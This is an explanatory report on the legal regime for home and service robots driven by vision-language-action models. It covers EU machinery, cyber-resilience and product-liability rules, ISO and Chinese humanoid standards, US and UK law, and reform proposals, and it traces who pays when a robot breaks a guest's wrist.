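The camera system may not need an outside assessment, because the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" and most learned systems stop learning before they are sold. Cristal Standards (2025), a website of the certification company Intertek, argues that a trained and frozen model still counts as self-evolving because its behaviour comes from learning and is hard to predict. Intertek sells AI assessments, so it benefits from this reading. The narrower reading, which covers only systems that keep learning after sale, would exempt nearly every detector on the market.

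The European Commission is preparing a guide that could settle the question, though it won't be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that experts endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026. At that point, less than three months before the Regulation takes effect, the editorial group had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

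The Commission can also add a category of machine to the list without a new law. It has to find a serious inherent risk, judged by how likely and how severe the harm is, and at least one further condition has to hold, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Robots driven by VLAs would probably meet both of those further conditions. A serious risk is harder to establish, because the Commission has to consider accident data from at least the previous four years, and home robots have hardly been on sale that long.

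### What the AI Omnibus changed

The EU had planned to apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems directly to machines, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, changed this on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

The text from the Council of the EU (2026) obliges the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, reflecting the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, logs and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission uses all that time, robots will be sold under the new Machinery Regulation for about 18 months without these requirements.

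In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. Where no harmonised standard exists, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to assess risks against current technical standards and take the latest science into account, because otherwise they may be liable for damage.

The added requirements will probably not cover the French company's VLA either. They apply to high-risk AI, and a machine component counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine requires third-party assessment. The company's camera system might meet both conditions.

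The Omnibus keeps the old arrangement for home robots that count as radio equipment. The AI Act's requirements could therefore apply directly to such a robot from August 2028, but not to an identical one in a care home. The practical difference may be small, since makers can assess most radio equipment themselves.

### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Suppose a contractor retrains a care home's robot to help patients out of bed. The contractor takes on the manufacturer's duties if this is a *substantial modification*, which has to meet four conditions:

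1. The change comes after the sale, and may be physical or digital.
2. The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. It makes new protection necessary, either guards that require changes to the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength.

Lifting a patient could tip the robot over, so this contractor would probably become a manufacturer. A contractor who trained the robot to serve hot coffee might not become one. Scalding is a new hazard, but the fourth condition isn't met if nobody needs to add a guard or strengthen the robot.

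The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risks. In practice, every modifier needs at least a rough assessment to tell whether they have become a manufacturer.

The French company's own planned updates don't count as substantial modifications. That is sensible for small corrections, but it lets the company decide how broadly to describe its plans. Private owners who modify a robot for their own use don't become manufacturers.

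### Documents and records

The company must keep a technical file with its risk assessment and test results for ten years. An authority with good reason can also demand the source code of safety-related software. But the Regulation defines source code as something written in a programming language that people can understand, and a VLA's weights are billions of numbers. An inspector could therefore read the program that runs the model without learning why the robot's arm moved as it did.

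The company may also not know what the original VLA was trained on, because some developers of open robot models publish little about their training data. It can at least record the hash of the file it downloaded, the data it added and the tests it ran afterwards.

Perlo and colleagues report that the Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, and that the AI Act requires at least six months. A company can satisfy both rules by keeping its data for a year, although Perlo and colleagues call them contradictory. A harder problem is that neither period helps if the robot never recorded the images its vision-language-action (VLA) model used.

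### Updates and reports

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Makers will also have to check third-party components, including open-source ones, and report any security flaws they find to whoever maintains the component. The April 2027 robot is exempt from most of these requirements unless someone substantially modifies it after 11 December 2027.

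The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties already apply. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the robot, the company has to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of it, send details within 72 hours and deliver a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The company would therefore have to report the injury to the guest's wrist if someone hacked the robot, but the Act doesn't apply if the VLA simply got the distance wrong.

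Ordinary product law covers that case more loosely. A manufacturer that learns its product is dangerous has to correct or recall it and inform the national authorities. But it first has to hear about the accident, and the owner has no duty to report it. The manufacturer could make reports more likely by adding a report button to the robot's app.

### Who pays for the broken wrist

Under the Product Liability Directive, the guest can claim compensation from the French company without proving that it was careless. The guest has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused an injury. The directive counts software as a product. A company that meets every safety rule can still be liable, although a court will take the rules into account.

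Proving a defect in a model with billions of parameters would be difficult, so the Directive shifts some of that burden:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses.
- The court also presumes a defect if the robot obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- In very complex cases, it can presume the defect or its link to the injury if the guest shows that this is likely.

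The case can therefore continue even if a recording is missing. A robot arm that hits a bystander while unloading a dishwasher could well count as an obvious malfunction.

The company normally escapes liability if it shows that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't use this defence if the robot lacked a software update that it needed to stay safe and that the company could have supplied. This gives the company a financial reason to update the April robot, even though the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require it to.

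If a faulty gripper contributed to the accident, the body's supplier is liable too, and the guest can claim the full amount from either company. If the robot's maker were outside the EU, the guest could claim from its importer.

The VLA's developer may owe nothing, because the Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is less clear whether this exemption protects a large company that publishes a free model to attract paying customers. The French company remains liable for a defect in its robot even if the fault came from the free model, so it should test that model as if it had developed the model itself.

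If the owner had installed someone else's modified VLA from a hosting site, the company could argue that the modification caused the injury. The guest could then sue the owner, but would normally have to prove negligence. A hobbyist who shared the modified file for free would be hard to find and might have no money. The guest would be in a much weaker position than if the company had kept control of the software.

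### Which ISO standards a maker can use

A manufacturer can build its safety case on ISO standards, but some robots don't have a relevant standard yet. ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, in 2025.

Sources disagree on whether the new edition of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, has been published. Perlo and colleagues cite a 2025 edition, as does Ingold's *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (2026), but Le Fil Robotique reported in September 2026 that the new edition was still in the final approval stage. That report is later and specifically addresses publication status, so the 2014 edition was probably still current. If so, the French company would have to apply a standard written before VLAs existed.

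ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that have to balance actively, including two-legged ones. As of September, it had no publication date. It won't cover homes, so the maker of a walking household robot would still have to work out much of the safety assessment itself.

### China's humanoid standards

By October 2026, China had approved six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists their subjects as general rules, perception, planning, motion control, task operation and simulation platforms for testing. The perception standard is meant to make robots easier to compare. Gasgoo describes it as recommended, so companies do not have to follow it.

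China plans many more standards. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) covers a draft guideline from August, in which the industry ministry aims for at least 100 by 2028. They would include standards for safety, testing methods and a common format for identifying individual robots.

On 2 December 2026 the ministry announced a proposal to write a mandatory ethics standard, which some reports, such as Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026), wrongly call a draft. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) explains that the ministry asked for comments on starting the work, with 18 months for drafting. Even if work began at once, a draft might not be ready until the middle of 2028.

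According to Global Times (2026), the standard would require robots to identify themselves as robots the whole time they are switched on, and users to confirm intimate contact in advance. It would also limit emotional companionship and require companies to erase all data from scrapped robots. Other standards in the same package matter more for an injury like the guest's. According to N1, there are nine proposed mandatory standards, including ones on electrical and mechanical safety.

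The ethics standard would also give each robot a unique, tamper-proof identifier, which would help a maker find the robots affected by a recall. But the identifier stays the same when the owner installs a different VLA, so an investigator would still need the hash of the current build.

The main drafters include UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot, which make humanoid robots. They know how the machines fail, but they also have an interest in rules that their own products already meet.

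Chinese rules could have a large effect because China makes most humanoid robots. Mediafax's *China vrea să împiedice oamenii să se îndrăgostească de roboții umanoizi* puts China's 2025 output at about 12,800, or about 90 percent of the estimated world total. Global Times reports more than 40,000 for the first half of 2026 and an official forecast of over 100,000 for the year. At 100,000 a year, Chinese factories would make another 150,000 during the 18 months of drafting.

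China requires export licences from 29 December 2026 for certain legged robots and for some joints, software and technologies. The controls will also affect foreign companies that build on Chinese bodies. The French company's wheeled robot may not be covered, but a maker that buys legged bodies should check whether it will still be able to get spare joints and software updates. China justifies the controls by citing possible military uses, not safety in homes.

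### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) would handle the case of the broken wrist. A company has to tell the CPSC within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the agency can seek a recall. But the company generally doesn't need the agency's approval before selling a robot. When Ingold wrote in March 2026, the CPSC had no mandatory standard for AI-driven consumer robots, and its methods suited products that don't change after they leave the factory.

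The responsible agency depends on the setting. OSHA, the workplace regulator, would handle the same injury in a warehouse, and NHTSA handles self-driving cars. The Federal Trade Commission enforces rules on children's data, which a home robot's cameras can easily collect. Ingold found no agency with authority over all these risks. Some states have enacted laws for delivery robots on pavements, beginning with Virginia in 2017, but those laws don't cover robots inside homes.

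Compensation depends on state law. Most states hold sellers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. But when the design is at fault, many expect the injured person to show that a safer design was practical. The guest might find it easier to argue that the arm should have moved more slowly than to show how the VLA should have been trained.

In the United Kingdom, a home robot falls under general product-safety law, and the Health and Safety Executive oversees most robots at work. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products, including a robot with faulty software. It is less clear whether the Act covers software supplied separately, such as a downloaded vision-language-action (VLA) model.

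The UK's most developed law for autonomous machines is for vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how a car drives itself before the car can be authorised. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. A similar arrangement would let the guest get paid without having to work out which company caused the accident. But owners would have to buy insurance, and insurers don't yet have much data for pricing it.

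### What Perlo and colleagues would change

Perlo and colleagues identify three main gaps in the rules for physical safety. No certification process suits robots that move freely through homes, schools and shops. Few tests measure how safely such robots behave, and no law requires companies to run these tests. The rules for monitoring robots after sale are also vague. When a law requires that a machine can always be corrected, for example, it isn't clear whether this means stopping an arm during a movement or sending a new model a month later.

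One proposal would require robots to be certified before sale. The maker would describe the robot's training, its safety measures and where it may work, and auditors would check the claims. The requirements would depend on the risk, so a toy would face fewer than a driverless limousine. The proposal also includes event recorders, more safety research and clear rules on who is liable when the hardware and the model come from different companies.

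The common argument that existing law already covers much of this is largely true of compensation in the EU. The Product Liability Directive gives the guest a company to claim from, even if nobody can explain what the VLA did. The argument is weaker for prevention, since no outsider has to examine the VLA before it enters someone's kitchen.

Others object that early rules may require the wrong design. The head of Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid robot, wants voluntary industry-led standards instead of binding rules, according to Le Fil Robotique. Agility has a commercial interest in this, but the danger is real. A rule that every robot must cut its power in an emergency would suit a factory arm but would make a walking humanoid fall, possibly onto people.

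Lawmakers can reduce this danger by writing rules about results. For example, a limit on how hard a robot may hit someone applies to any design, whereas a rule about its brakes may not. Duties to report injuries and keep recordings depend even less on the design, so governments could introduce them first and use the data to write the other rules.

Updates need a different solution, because an outside assessor can't examine a new model every week. Ingold suggests copying US medical-device regulation, in which a maker can get advance approval for planned software changes. The maker describes what it may change, how it will test each version and which results would stop a release. Updates that stay within the plan then need no new approval. For a robot, the plan might allow retraining on new kitchens but require a new assessment before the robot handles knives.

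Ingold's liability proposal is less convincing. Companies that follow an approved safety framework would pay only if they were negligent, while all others would be liable without proof of fault. That rewards careful companies, but a guest injured by a compliant company's robot might get nothing, so the EU's approach protects the guest better.

### Whom an authority can reach

An authority's power depends mostly on whether it can find the person responsible and whether that person is in business. In the EU, the differences look roughly like this:

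| | Manufacturer | Fine-tuner | Hosting site | Private user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding them | The name is on the robot | Easy for a company, hard for an anonymous uploader | Easy | Usually only after an accident or a crime |
| Getting evidence | Technical file, test results, sample robots | The same, if they count as a manufacturer | Uploader's details and download counts, where the law allows | Normally needs a court order or a criminal investigation |
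| Stopping the harm | Sales ban, recall, corrected software | Order to stop supplying the model | Order to remove illegal files | Seizure of the device, in serious cases |
| Making them pay | Fines and compensation | The same for a company, little from a hobbyist | Fines for ignoring its legal duties | Compensation for negligence, or criminal penalties |
| What remains | Robots that nobody returns or updates | Copies on other people's devices | Copies on other sites | Any copy the user has hidden or shared |

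The Machinery Regulation covers products supplied for free if the supply is part of a commercial activity. A company that fine-tunes a detector meant to stop robots and gives it away is therefore supplying a safety component and has a manufacturer's duties. Someone who uploads the same detector as a hobby probably doesn't have those duties. AI law adds few duties for either of them, because a typical fine-tune uses far too little compute to make its author the provider of a general-purpose model.

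EU law doesn't generally require hosting sites to search for dangerous files, and it isn't illegal to share a vision-language-action (VLA) model that sometimes swings a robot's arm too far. An authority could often ask for no more than a warning on the download page. If the model runs on a locked home robot, the authority doesn't need the hosting site's help, because it can order the manufacturer to correct the software on every robot that still connects.
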